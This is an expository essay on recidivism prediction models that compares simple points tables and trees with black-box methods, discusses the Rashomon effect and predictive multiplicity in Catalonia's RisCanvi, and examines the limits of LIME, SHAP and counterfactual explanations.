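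A list of weights can also mislead readers about which facts affect a prediction. The regression gives 0.63 for five or more prior arrests, −0.20 for being 40 or over, and small positive weights for three other facts that add up to 0.29. It predicts an arrest if the total is above 0.31. Anyone with five or more prior arrests therefore has at least 0.43 and gets a "yes", and anyone with fewer has at most 0.29 and gets a "no". The other four weights, including the one for age, never change the prediction. The regression is equivalent to asking whether someone has five or more prior arrests, which identifies 418 of the 590 reoffenders.

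The score for domestic violence gives 4 points for a prior misdemeanour arrest, 3 for a felony arrest, 2 for a domestic violence arrest and 1 for a first imprisonment between the ages of 18 and 24. It flags anyone with more than 3 points. Strangely, it subtracts 5 points for misconduct in prison, so breaking prison rules lowers a prisoner's predicted risk. In the data, about 1% of prisoners with a misconduct record were later arrested for domestic violence, compared with 3.5% of all prisoners. This difference may only reflect which states kept good records of misconduct. The full lasso regression also lowers the predicted risk for misconduct, but there it is one of 31 weights and easy to overlook.

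Those 31 weights add very little accuracy. In a group of 1,000 released prisoners, 35 of whom police arrest for domestic violence, the score and the regression each correctly flag about 30. The score wrongly flags 444 people and the regression 442. Both would be poor grounds for detaining anyone, since police later arrest only about 6% of the people they flag for domestic violence.

### Broward County and Kentucky

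SLIM predicts only yes or no. Its successor, RiskSLIM, also uses whole-number points but converts the total into a probability, as in the three-line Broward table shown earlier. Wang and colleagues compared RiskSLIM with other methods on data from 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explainable boosting machine, which makes a graph for each fact, and for some pairs of facts, and adds up the values from those graphs. A judge can look at each graph and see, for example, how the risk changes with age. They class the model as interpretable, but it uses too many facts for anyone to work through by hand.

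| AUC for a new charge within two years | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-interpretable model | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Greedy tree (CART) | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not tested |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best interpretable models perform about as well as the best black boxes. Across 12 prediction problems in each place, the gap was never more than 0.026 in Broward or 0.015 in Kentucky. But the best interpretable model was usually the boosting machine or something of similar size. The Kentucky tree also did well, but it could be up to ten splits deep, which allows as many as 1,024 leaves.

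The Kentucky points tables, which a clerk could work out by hand, scored between 0.027 and 0.069 lower in AUC than the black box. For predicting a new charge within two years, the gap was 0.051, or about a fifth of the black box's advantage over guessing. In 100 random pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, the table would put about five more pairs in the wrong order than the black box would.

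That table gives one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five prior arrests. It sorts a quarter of a million people into only four groups, so it can't distinguish between people in the same group. A longer table might recover much of the loss. Another model by Wang and colleagues used 28 cut-offs on 14 facts and reached 0.748, though its weights were decimals. They did not test tables of intermediate length, such as eight or ten lines. A full search took too long, so they first used a regression to narrow RiskSLIM's options to between 12 and 20 cut-offs. Even a short table might therefore be able to score higher than 0.708.

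The Broward results are less certain because the AUCs varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next. Neither the boosting machine's deficit of 0.006 nor the order of RiskSLIM and COMPAS is meaningful. The best "non-interpretable" models there were just a logistic regression and another weighted sum, while the random forest and the boosted trees scored only 0.658 and 0.655. With fewer than 2,000 records, a complicated method has little chance of finding patterns that a simple one would miss. In Kentucky, which had over 100 times as many records, boosted trees came first on every problem.

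A three-line table performs about as well as COMPAS, which can draw on 137 inputs. That is still striking, though the comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS. Its developers seem to have designed it for people on parole, while Broward County used it before trial. The table also had the advantage of being built from Broward's own data.

### Moving a model from one place to another

Wang and colleagues built models in each place and tested them in the other to measure how much better a model predicts in the place it was built for. They used only the information that both sets of records contained.

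| AUC for a new charge within two years | Kentucky model in Kentucky | Broward model in Kentucky | Broward model in Broward | Kentucky model in Broward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.757 | 0.689 | 0.659 | 0.617 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.663 | 0.612 |
| Greedy tree (CART) | 0.746 | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.595 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.704 | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.568 |

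Every model, including the simple ones, did worse outside the state it was built in, by between 0.03 and 0.12. But a points table built from local records was at least as accurate as the best model of any kind from the other state for all six types of offence in Kentucky and for four of the six in Broward. An agency that has to choose between a simple model built from its own records and a sophisticated one from another state should generally take the simple one.

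Some of the loss occurs because the risk of a new charge peaks later in Kentucky, in the early to middle thirties, than in Broward, where it is highest between 18 and 29. The Broward table gives a point to people aged 31 or younger, so some of the people most likely to reoffend in Kentucky would not get that point. A Kentucky official could spot this problem by reading the table. Some of the loss may also come from the records, because Wang and colleagues counted any charge in Broward but only charges that led to conviction in Kentucky.

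The Public Safety Assessment shows that a model can transfer to new places better than this. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and in Kentucky it predicted both new charges of any kind and new violent charges as well as the local RiskSLIM table did. A model built on data from many places may pick up fewer local quirks.

Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*, review other studies suggesting that location can affect predictive performance more consistently than race does. They also say that studies repeatedly find that interpretable models need not be much less accurate when the data are structured records. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a systematic review, cites an earlier review that found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical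 prediction, and a study in which random forests predicted sexual reoffending no better than logistic regression did.

### Untrained volunteers

COMPAS's accuracy may be easy to match. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that online volunteers with no expertise predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. Wang and colleagues cite research by Angelino and colleagues, who found that COMPAS was no more accurate than very simple models using age and criminal history.

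In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin, Sharad Goel and colleagues responded to the Dartmouth study by repeating its experiment and then changing it. According to Scientific American, they added other sets of data, a second commercial tool and a model of their own, and tested predictions of violent crime separately. They also stopped telling volunteers after each prediction whether it had been right, since people who make such predictions at work seldom find out so quickly. In some tests, volunteers received ten more facts about each person, including employment, substance use and mental health. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reports that volunteers with the extra facts and no feedback were right 60% of the time, while the tool was right 89%.

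The 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people in that test reoffended. If only 11% did, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be just as accurate. Volunteers without feedback had no way to learn how common reoffending was, and may have lost most of their accuracy by predicting it too often. If so, their errors came more from misjudging the overall rate than from misjudging individuals.

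Lin and colleagues found that the extra facts had not confused the volunteers, but that the models had made better use of them. Most of the data in the comparisons so far came from criminal records, where a few facts contain most of the information. With richer data, simple models might fall further behind because they ignore most of the facts available.

### Richer records in Georgia

For its forecasting challenge, the National Institute of Justice gave competing teams records of people on parole in Georgia, tested their forecasts on records it had held back, and awarded prizes for accuracy and fairness. It did not emphasise interpretability. One winning team later admitted that it had "gamed" the fairness measure.

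*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) compared eight methods on these records. The records cover 25,835 people who went on parole between 2013 and 2015, 58% of whom committed a new crime within three years. They include criminal history, drug tests, employment and gang membership.

| Model | AUC | Correct predictions |
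|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.81 | 74% |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 73% |
| Logistic regression (lasso) | 0.77 | 71% |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 71% |
| Greedy tree with 64 leaves | 0.74 | 69% |

Here the black-box model, boosted trees, correctly predicts the outcomes of about 30 more people per 1,000 on parole than the regression does, and about 50 more than the tree. The regression keeps about 87% of the boosted trees' advantage over guessing, and the tree keeps about 77%. Neither of these "interpretable" models is small. The regression could use up to 62 inputs, and the tree was too large to print in the paper.

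A much smaller tree might not have done any worse. Babbar and colleagues grew small trees on data from the same contest, and these misclassified 30.4% of people, compared with 31% for this tree. The two studies may have divided the records differently, but if the figures are comparable, most of the accuracy gap comes from using a single tree rather than from keeping it short. Ingram and colleagues did not test a points table, so we don't know how much accuracy one would lose on these data.

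The gap also depends on facts that a parole board does not have when it decides. The most important input in the tree was the percentage of days a person had worked while on parole, and the next was the number of jobs held in that time. These might even partly reflect the outcome, because a person who is arrested may stop working as a result. Without these facts, all the models would probably be less accurate, and the black box could lose some of its lead. A parole officer who reviews a case after a year does have them, and has the best reason to consider a more complicated model.

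### Court records, transcripts and language models

Much of what officials know about a person is in hearing transcripts and case notes. Newer models can take this text directly as input, but points tables and small trees can't.

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city, including the clerks' notes. The model predicts the outcome of the next court proceeding, such as a guilty plea or a decision on bond, rather than reoffending. It got 57% of these outcomes right, compared with 18% for random guesses weighted by how common each outcome was. An older type of neural network got 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. All these figures are somewhat too high, because Rosen and Culotta told the models how many outcomes to name each time. They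 did not test a short interpretable model, so the results provide little evidence of how much accuracy one would give up, even on this task.

Laqueur, of the University of California, Davis, and Copus, of the University of Missouri–Kansas City, report a more direct test in *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026). They used seven language models to estimate the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings, and compared the estimates with those of a conventional machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases, using 91 facts from administrative records. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the conventional model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for this task.

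With only 113 cases, the size of the lead is uncertain. If 30 of those people were arrested again, for example, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. The lead could also come more from the transcripts than from the model that used them, since the conventional model did not use what the prisoners told the board.

Another result supports that explanation. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to predict recidivism from an ordinary table of facts about defendants, because its general knowledge might help. Its predictions added nothing to the ordinary variables and a random forest. But this was a weak test, because none of the ordinary variables predicted recidivism well in those data either.

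Laqueur and Copus found that the reasons GPT-5 generated for its predictions did not reliably explain them. A parole board that used GPT-5 would gain accuracy from the transcript but could not follow how the model had used it.

A points table might capture some of the same information if someone first turned the text into a few plain facts, such as whether the prisoner has a job offer or accepts responsibility for the crime. Language models can do this. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used one to sort written exchanges between people in correctional facilities into categories the researchers had defined in advance, to study how residents influence each other. An official could check each label against the transcript and correct it before adding up the points. We don't know whether such a table would come close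 to GPT-5's accuracy.

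## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Very different methods often predict recidivism from ordinary criminal records with almost the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman saw this pattern in many kinds of data and in 2001 named it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The effect helps explain why short points tables and small trees do so well. It also makes individual predictions harder to justify, because two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions for the same person.

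### Why a simple model is often among the best

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error any of them achieves:

Rashomon set = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ

F is the collection of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with up to four questions in a row. θ (theta) is the margin. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of people and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies 31% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

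*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that when many models in a class are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. It begins with an artificial example. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are nearly as accurate as the best, and 500 of the 100,000, chosen at random, are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is nearly as accurate as the best is about 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If only one of the 100,000 models were that accurate, the chance that it would be among the 500 simple ones would be 0.5%.

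Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample of complicated ones, so they prove another result under more realistic conditions. They assume that every near-best complicated model has a simple model close to it, and that small differences between models cause only small differences in error. Under these assumptions, a larger and more varied Rashomon set contains more simple models. It is only a conjecture that real data usually meet conditions like these.

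They tested the conjecture on 38 public datasets, using five methods that ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five methods performed within about five percentage points of each other. But the methods sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small. If several methods perform about equally well, an agency therefore has good reason to look for a simple model, but no guarantee of finding one.

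Five percentage points is also a loose threshold for calling two models equally accurate. By that threshold, the boosted trees and the single tree tied on the Georgia parole data, although the single tree made about 50 more mistakes per 1,000 people.

### The role of noise

Some of what determines reoffending is not in any record, such as whether a person will find work next spring. Statisticians call this unpredictable part noise, and it narrows the gap in accuracy between good and mediocre models. Suppose that without noise, one model would be wrong about 10% of people and a simpler one about 20%. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, a model's error rises from e to e + 0.3 × (1 − 2e), which is 34% for the better model and 38% for the simpler one. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, so if the Rashomon set includes every model within five points of the best, the simpler model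 now belongs to it.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give a longer argument with four steps, and the evidence for each is different:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. They prove this for several kinds of noise.
2. More variable errors make accuracy on the training data a less reliable guide to accuracy on new people. They prove that an upper limit on the difference rises, which is weaker than proving that the difference itself does.
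3. Analysts who notice the difference switch to a simpler kind of model. In experiments on four datasets, standard checks favoured shallower trees as the researchers added noise.
4. A larger share of the simpler models is near the best. They prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and found the same pattern in calculations on 19 datasets.

In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

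Boosted trees came first on every prediction problem in Kentucky, though usually by a small margin, so Semenova and colleagues' claim that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate is too strong for recidivism. The amount of noise also depends on what the agency knows. An arrest that looks random from a criminal record may be partly predictable from a parole hearing. Their argument therefore supports using a simple model with the information at hand, but it doesn't justify giving up the search for better information.

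### Listing the near-best trees

Until recently, algorithms gave an analyst only one good tree. Newer algorithms list all or nearly all of the Rashomon set, which is a large job because there are so many possible trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 8.4 × 10^18 for trees built from 20 yes-or-no facts with up to four questions in a row.

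Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, generate the trees in order from best to worst. For each possible first question, their algorithm keeps one ranked list of subtrees for the people who answer yes and another for those who answer no. Suppose the best subtree on each side adds 0.10 to the total penalty for errors and leaves, so the best complete tree scores 0.20. If the second-best subtrees score 0.40 and 0.32, the next tree pairs the 0.32 subtree with the best one from the other side, for a total of 0.42. The algorithm combines further subtrees only as needed, so an agency can stop after the best thousand trees. The algorithm ran up to 100 times faster than the previous method.

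PRAXIS, Heile and colleagues' algorithm, saves more time by approximating. Before exploring a question, it quickly builds a reasonable tree for each answer and discards the question if their combined score is too far from the best. This can miss some near-best trees, but in tests PRAXIS usually found almost all of them. The search for falling trees by Babbar and colleagues also returns a full set of near-best trees.

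With such a list, an agency can choose a tree after seeing the options. In the earlier example of 200 people, a search for the best tree returned only the three-leaf tree. A list of every tree within 2% of the best score would also include the four-leaf tree, which a parole board might prefer. A court could also discard every tree that uses postcode, then compare the remaining trees' error rates for different groups. The court would not have to turn these preferences into a formula before the search.

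### Two trees and one young man

Choosing one model from a list of equally accurate ones is harder to defend when the choice changes what happens to someone. Suppose an agency finds two equally accurate decision trees for a hypothetical group of 1,000 people. Both flag everyone with three or more prior convictions and no one else aged 25 or over. Among people under 25 with fewer than three convictions, the court-date tree flags those who have ever missed a hearing, while the job tree flags those who are out of work.

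| Group | People | Reoffended | Court-date tree | Job tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more convictions | 400 | 260 | Flag | Flag |
| Fewer convictions, 25 or over | 400 | 100 | No flag | No flag |
| Fewer convictions, under 25: | | | | |
| missed a hearing, no job | 60 | 40 | Flag | Flag |
| missed a hearing, has a job | 40 | 20 | Flag | No flag |
| never missed a hearing, no job | 40 | 20 | No flag | Flag |
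| never missed a hearing, has a job | 60 | 15 | No flag | No flag |

Each tree misclassifies 315 people, and the trees agree about 920 of the 1,000. They disagree about a 22-year-old man who has a job and one conviction and once missed a hearing. If the agency uses the court-date tree, an officer can tell him that it flagged him because he is under 25 and missed a hearing. That explanation is complete and correct, but it does not justify using this tree instead of an equally accurate one that would not flag him.

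More careful testing on the same data would not settle the disagreement, because two equally accurate models are each right about exactly half of the people on whom they disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) recounts that Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas call the resulting difficulty a "crisis of justifiability". Black boxes have the same problem, and a defendant is less likely to notice it in them. But it still limits what a readable model can offer, because someone has to justify choosing that model.

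In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how many people such choices could affect. They used eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, and considered only linear models. In the COMPAS data, the best model was wrong about 33% of people. Another model, with an error rate only one percentage point higher, changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best model's. Across the eight datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%.

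Low accuracy makes this much disagreement possible. Two models can disagree only about people whom one of them misclassifies, so models that are each wrong about 33% of people can disagree about at most 66%, while models that are each wrong about 5% can disagree about at most 10%. The disagreement can also affect racial groups unequally. For violent rearrest in the COMPAS data, the choice of model could change the prediction for 73% of African Americans and 37% of white people.

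The 44% is a worst case, because Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse each person's prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 regressions with ordinary software, the share fell to 10%. An agency that compares only the models it has built will therefore underestimate the problem. Adding a secondary goal may not settle which model to use. After Marx and colleagues selected for equal accuracy across racial groups, 102 competing models remained.

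A different prediction may not lead to a different decision, because a judge or officer may overrule the prediction. Researchers have rarely tested whether different predictions change decisions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions that randomly varied which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw.

### New scores for Catalonia's prisons

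*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses logistic regression to rate a prisoner's risk as low, medium or high based on 43 facts about them. Twenty of these facts are fixed, such as age at first offence, and the other 23 can change, such as education or drug use.

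Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. A return to prison does not prove it, because courts are sometimes so slow that a person finishes one sentence and then goes back for a crime committed before it. Singh and Castillo therefore wrote the legal rules into an algorithm that ignores cases connected with the sentence just served and looks for a new crime, within five years of release, that led back to prison. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the results and explained any mistakes, and the two sides repeated this until they agreed. The algorithm labelled 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data, and found that 39% were followed by reoffending.

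Singh and Castillo then used SLIM to build whole-number scoring systems with a monotonicity constraint, which means that an improvement in any of the 43 facts can never raise the score. The constraint would have ruled out the score in the previous section that took off five points for misconduct in prison. It does not guarantee that an improvement lowers the score, because a fact can have a weight of zero.

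They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended. For every 1,000 such people, the results would be:

| Model | Reoffenders missed (of 290) | Others flagged (of 710) |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 244 | 37 |
| Boosted trees | 35 | 331 |
| Points score | 49 | 305 |

RisCanvi's overall accuracy was 71.5%, higher than the points score's 64.6%, but only because RisCanvi flagged so few people. A rule that flagged nobody would have been 71% accurate. Singh and Castillo therefore emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders flagged and the share of non-reoffenders not flagged. Balanced accuracy was 55% for RisCanvi, 70% for the points score and 71% for the boosted trees. Singh and Castillo did not report AUCs, so it is unclear how much of the gain over RisCanvi comes from ranking people better and how much from flagging more people.

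The comparison with boosted trees, which an outside audit had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement, is more informative because both models flagged similar numbers of people. The boosted trees' balanced accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the points score's on the training data, but only 0.7 points higher on the people released in 2019. As the noise argument would lead us to expect, much of what the complicated model had learned did not apply to new people.

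### How often the scores agreed

Singh and Castillo next searched for scores that were almost as accurate but had more equal error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 within a margin of one percentage point. Two of these scores, picked at random, agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time.

To judge whether 91% is high, they worked out the lowest agreement possible. If r of K models misclassify a person, then r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement across everyone is lowest when the models spread their mistakes as evenly as possible, which gives

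average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1) ÷ 2]

where μ is the average number of models that misclassify a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. If each of the 78 scores were wrong about 35% of people, as the single points score was, μ would be 27.3 and the minimum about 54%. That is also roughly how often the scores would agree if they made their mistakes independently. In fact they mostly made the same mistakes. Most of the disagreements were about people whose scores lay close to the threshold.

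This is less reassuring than it sounds, because all 78 scores agreed about only 70% of people. For the other 30%, roughly 560 of those released in 2019, the prediction depended on which score the prison used. That 30% should be compared with the 44% in the COMPAS data. It may be lower because Singh and Castillo accepted only scores that met the monotonicity constraint and had similar error rates across groups. But they also counted disagreements only among the scores their search returned, the approach that gave 10% instead of 44% for COMPAS, so their result doesn't show how many people's predictions some other acceptable score could reverse.

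The weights also varied greatly from one score to another. Two scores could give a prisoner the same rating for different reasons, so a prisoner who asks which problem to work on could get a different answer depending on which score was used.

### Assigning the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores produces. The prison would then flag a person only if every score did. In the invented example, the agency would flag neither the 22-year-old nor anyone else the two trees disagree about. It would still make 315 mistakes in total, but it would miss 20 more reoffenders and wrongly flag 20 fewer people than with either tree alone.

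The trade-off was more favourable in Catalonia. Of every 1,000 people released, the policy would miss 90 reoffenders and wrongly flag 197 other people, while the single points score would miss 49 and wrongly flag 305. The policy would therefore wrongly flag 108 fewer people but miss 41 more reoffenders. This is worthwhile if a missed reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag. The Los Angeles sheriff's department, which considered a missed household several times worse than a false alarm, would probably have rejected that trade-off. Even so, the policy would miss far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi does now.

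The policy's balanced accuracy was 70.6%, slightly higher than the single score's. Singh and Castillo found that the policy also beat averaging the scores or picking one at random. Some of this success may come from flagging fewer people. The single score wrongly flagged 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data but 43% of those released in 2019, so it was too severe for the later group. Raising its threshold might have helped as much, but Singh and Castillo did not report that comparison.

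Singh and Castillo base their legal argument on *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Article 67 of Spain's 1979 prison law requires a final report with a "probability judgment" about the prisoner's future behaviour, which implies that the assessment is uncertain. They conclude that the prisoner should have the benefit of that uncertainty. They add that prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule and so cannot show that an equally valid rule would have treated them better, although EU law requires someone who alleges discrimination to produce initial evidence. The policy in effect gives prisoners the more favourable result without requiring them to show this. Each rating also still comes from one readable score rather than an average of 78.

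The principle usually applies to doubt about whether someone committed a crime, and extending it to forecasts shifts more of the risk to future victims. It also does not determine how many scores to consult. Adding a score to the pool can only lower a person's rating or leave it unchanged, so an agency could make the policy as lenient as it liked by searching longer or accepting a wider margin. The agency would have to fix the pool in advance and defend that choice.

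Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions, but Catalan prisons also use RisCanvi to plan rehabilitation, where a low rating could keep a prisoner off a programme. When police assess domestic violence, the lowest rating could leave a victim without protection.

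## What explanations of a black box can and cannot show

If Catalonia's prisons replaced RisCanvi with boosted trees rather than a points score, they could try to explain each rating afterwards with a second method. The argument for interpretable models assumes that these post-hoc explanations do not show how the model reached its prediction. We can test this most easily by explaining a model whose workings we already know.

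### One defendant, three explanations

Suppose a court uses a secret tool that predicts rearrest from age and prior arrests. To keep the arithmetic short, everyone in this invented population has one, three or five prior arrests, and the six groups below are equally large. The tool gives these risks:

| | One prior arrest | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| 25 or over | 15% | 20% | 34% |

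A risk of 50% or more counts as high, and 30% to 49% as medium. The tool gives a 22-year-old man with five prior arrests a risk of 66%, so his rating is high. He and his lawyer cannot see the table.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple stand-in for the black box that needs to work only near one person. The software invents many people who resemble the defendant, runs the black box on each, and fits a short formula to the results, counting the closest matches most. Suppose the invented people are aged 20 to 24 and have three or five arrests. The black box gives them 45% or 66%, whatever their age, so the stand-in is:

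risk = 13.5 + 10.5 × number of arrests

The explanation is correct for everyone it was fitted to, but it gives a 30-year-old with five arrests a risk of 66%, while the black box gives 34%. If the software had included people up to the age of 30, the explanation would have given age some weight too. The explanation therefore depends on how wide a range of people the software includes.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a formula from game theory. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the share of input j as

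φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. v(S) is the average prediction for people who match the defendant on the inputs in S. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when j is added.

Two inputs have only two possible orders. The average prediction is 35% for everyone, 47% for people under 25, 50% for people with five arrests, and 66% for people with both.

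| | Added first | Added second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 25 | 47 − 35 = 12 | 66 − 50 = 16 | 14 points |
| Five prior arrests | 50 − 35 = 15 | 66 − 47 = 19 | 17 points |

The shares always add up to the gap between the person's prediction and the average, here 31 points. With 34 inputs there would be 2^34 (about 17 billion) sets to consider, so the software uses shortcuts or approximations.

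A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have changed the result. For example, with two fewer arrests, this defendant would have a risk of 45% and a medium rating. Anyone who can run the tool can confirm this by entering three arrests instead of five.

### Why the explanations disagree

LIME attributes the prediction entirely to arrests, while SHAP attributes almost as much to age as to arrests. Both are correct. LIME measures how the prediction changes when the defendant's facts change slightly, and a 22-year-old who turns 23 keeps the same predicted risk. SHAP compares his prediction with the average for the whole population, half of whom are 25 or over. If the analyst compared him only with other people under 25, the average would be 47%, and SHAP would attribute all 19 points to arrests and none to age.

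In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including the COMPAS data, and found that the methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The data scientists they studied often chose between the explanations by a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. If a defence lawyer and a prosecutor used different methods, they could therefore disagree about the reasons for a defendant's score, and checking the calculations would not resolve the dispute.

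SHAP shares also don't show what would have changed the rating, which many defendants would want to know. A second tool could give people under 25 risks of 15%, 60% and 66% for one, three and five arrests, and otherwise match the first. All four averages in the calculation would stay the same, so the shares would again be 14 and 17 points. But with two fewer arrests, the defendant would no longer be rated high by the first tool, while the second would give a risk of 60%, which is still rated high.

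Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally in 2024 that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a prediction responds when an input changes. The proof doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary recidivism models, but it does mean that even a plausible set of shares may not show how changing an input would affect the prediction. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which is how a counterfactual works.

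### Must every explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that any model used to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong if it cannot replace the black box. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them.

A court that has the black box's rating for each defendant can compare it with the rating from the simpler model used to explain the black box. If the two differed for about 200 of 2,000 defendants, the court could discard those explanations. It would still not know whether the two models gave the other 1,800 defendants the same ratings for the same reasons.

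For Rudin, the more important problem is that a stand-in model can reproduce a model's predictions while using completely different facts. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a stand-in could predict the ratings fairly well with the rule that people will be arrested because they are Black. A judge would be wrong to conclude that the original model used that rule.

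SHAP can make the same mistake when v(S) is an average over real people, as in the formula above. Suppose a tool uses only arrests and assigns a risk of 60% to people with many and 20% to people with few. Groups A and B are the same size, and a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B have many arrests. The average risk is then 40% overall and 50% in group B. For a member of group B with many arrests, SHAP attributes 15 percentage points to arrests and 5 to group membership, even though the tool doesn't use group membership. Another version of SHAP fills in the missing facts at random and attributes nothing to group membership, but it may run the tool on combinations of facts that hardly anyone has.

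Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would be an improvement, because a trend can be useful without showing how the model makes its predictions. For example, a developer who sees that postcode gets a large share of the credit for the predictions has a good reason to investigate.

Rudin's argument doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they aren't imitations of the model. The statement about two fewer arrests is exactly true of the first tool, though it omits almost everything else about how the tool works. The statement that the man would be rated medium if he were 25 is equally true. An agency that prints only the sentence about arrests makes the rating look like a result of his conduct, while one that prints only the sentence about age makes it look like a result of something he couldn't control. Both sentences describe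 the tool, so a probation officer can't learn from either what would make the man less likely to reoffend.

The premise about post-hoc explanations therefore holds if users need to see how the model reached its prediction, but it is too strong if they only need the answer to a specific question, such as whether correcting an error would change the rating. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether explanations improve people's decisions.

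Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, go further than Rudin and conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. Their main reason is that, without making assumptions about causes, an analyst cannot tell from records of people and their scores what would happen if a person's group changed and everything else relevant stayed the same. For example, if everyone in group B had many arrests and nobody in group A did, a tool that used arrests would produce the same records as one that used group membership.

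An auditor who can run the tool is in a better position, because they can change a person's group or arrest count and see directly whether the score changes. They still have to decide which differences between groups justify different scores. Popoola and Sheppard cite several studies showing that a model's owner can produce harmless-looking explanations for a harmful model. They also cite research by Begley and colleagues, who found that explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities.

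### ProPublica's stand-in for COMPAS

ProPublica's journalists had COMPAS scores but could not run the tool. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They then fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person medium or high risk instead of low. The regression's inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

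Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica reported that, after a regression accounted for the other inputs, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general recidivism and 77% more likely for violent recidivism. They told the public that the regression had "isolated the effect of race".

The 45% applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. Under the published weights, his chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, and the relative difference falls to 26%. A single percentage for all defendants therefore simplifies the regression, which is a simplification of COMPAS.

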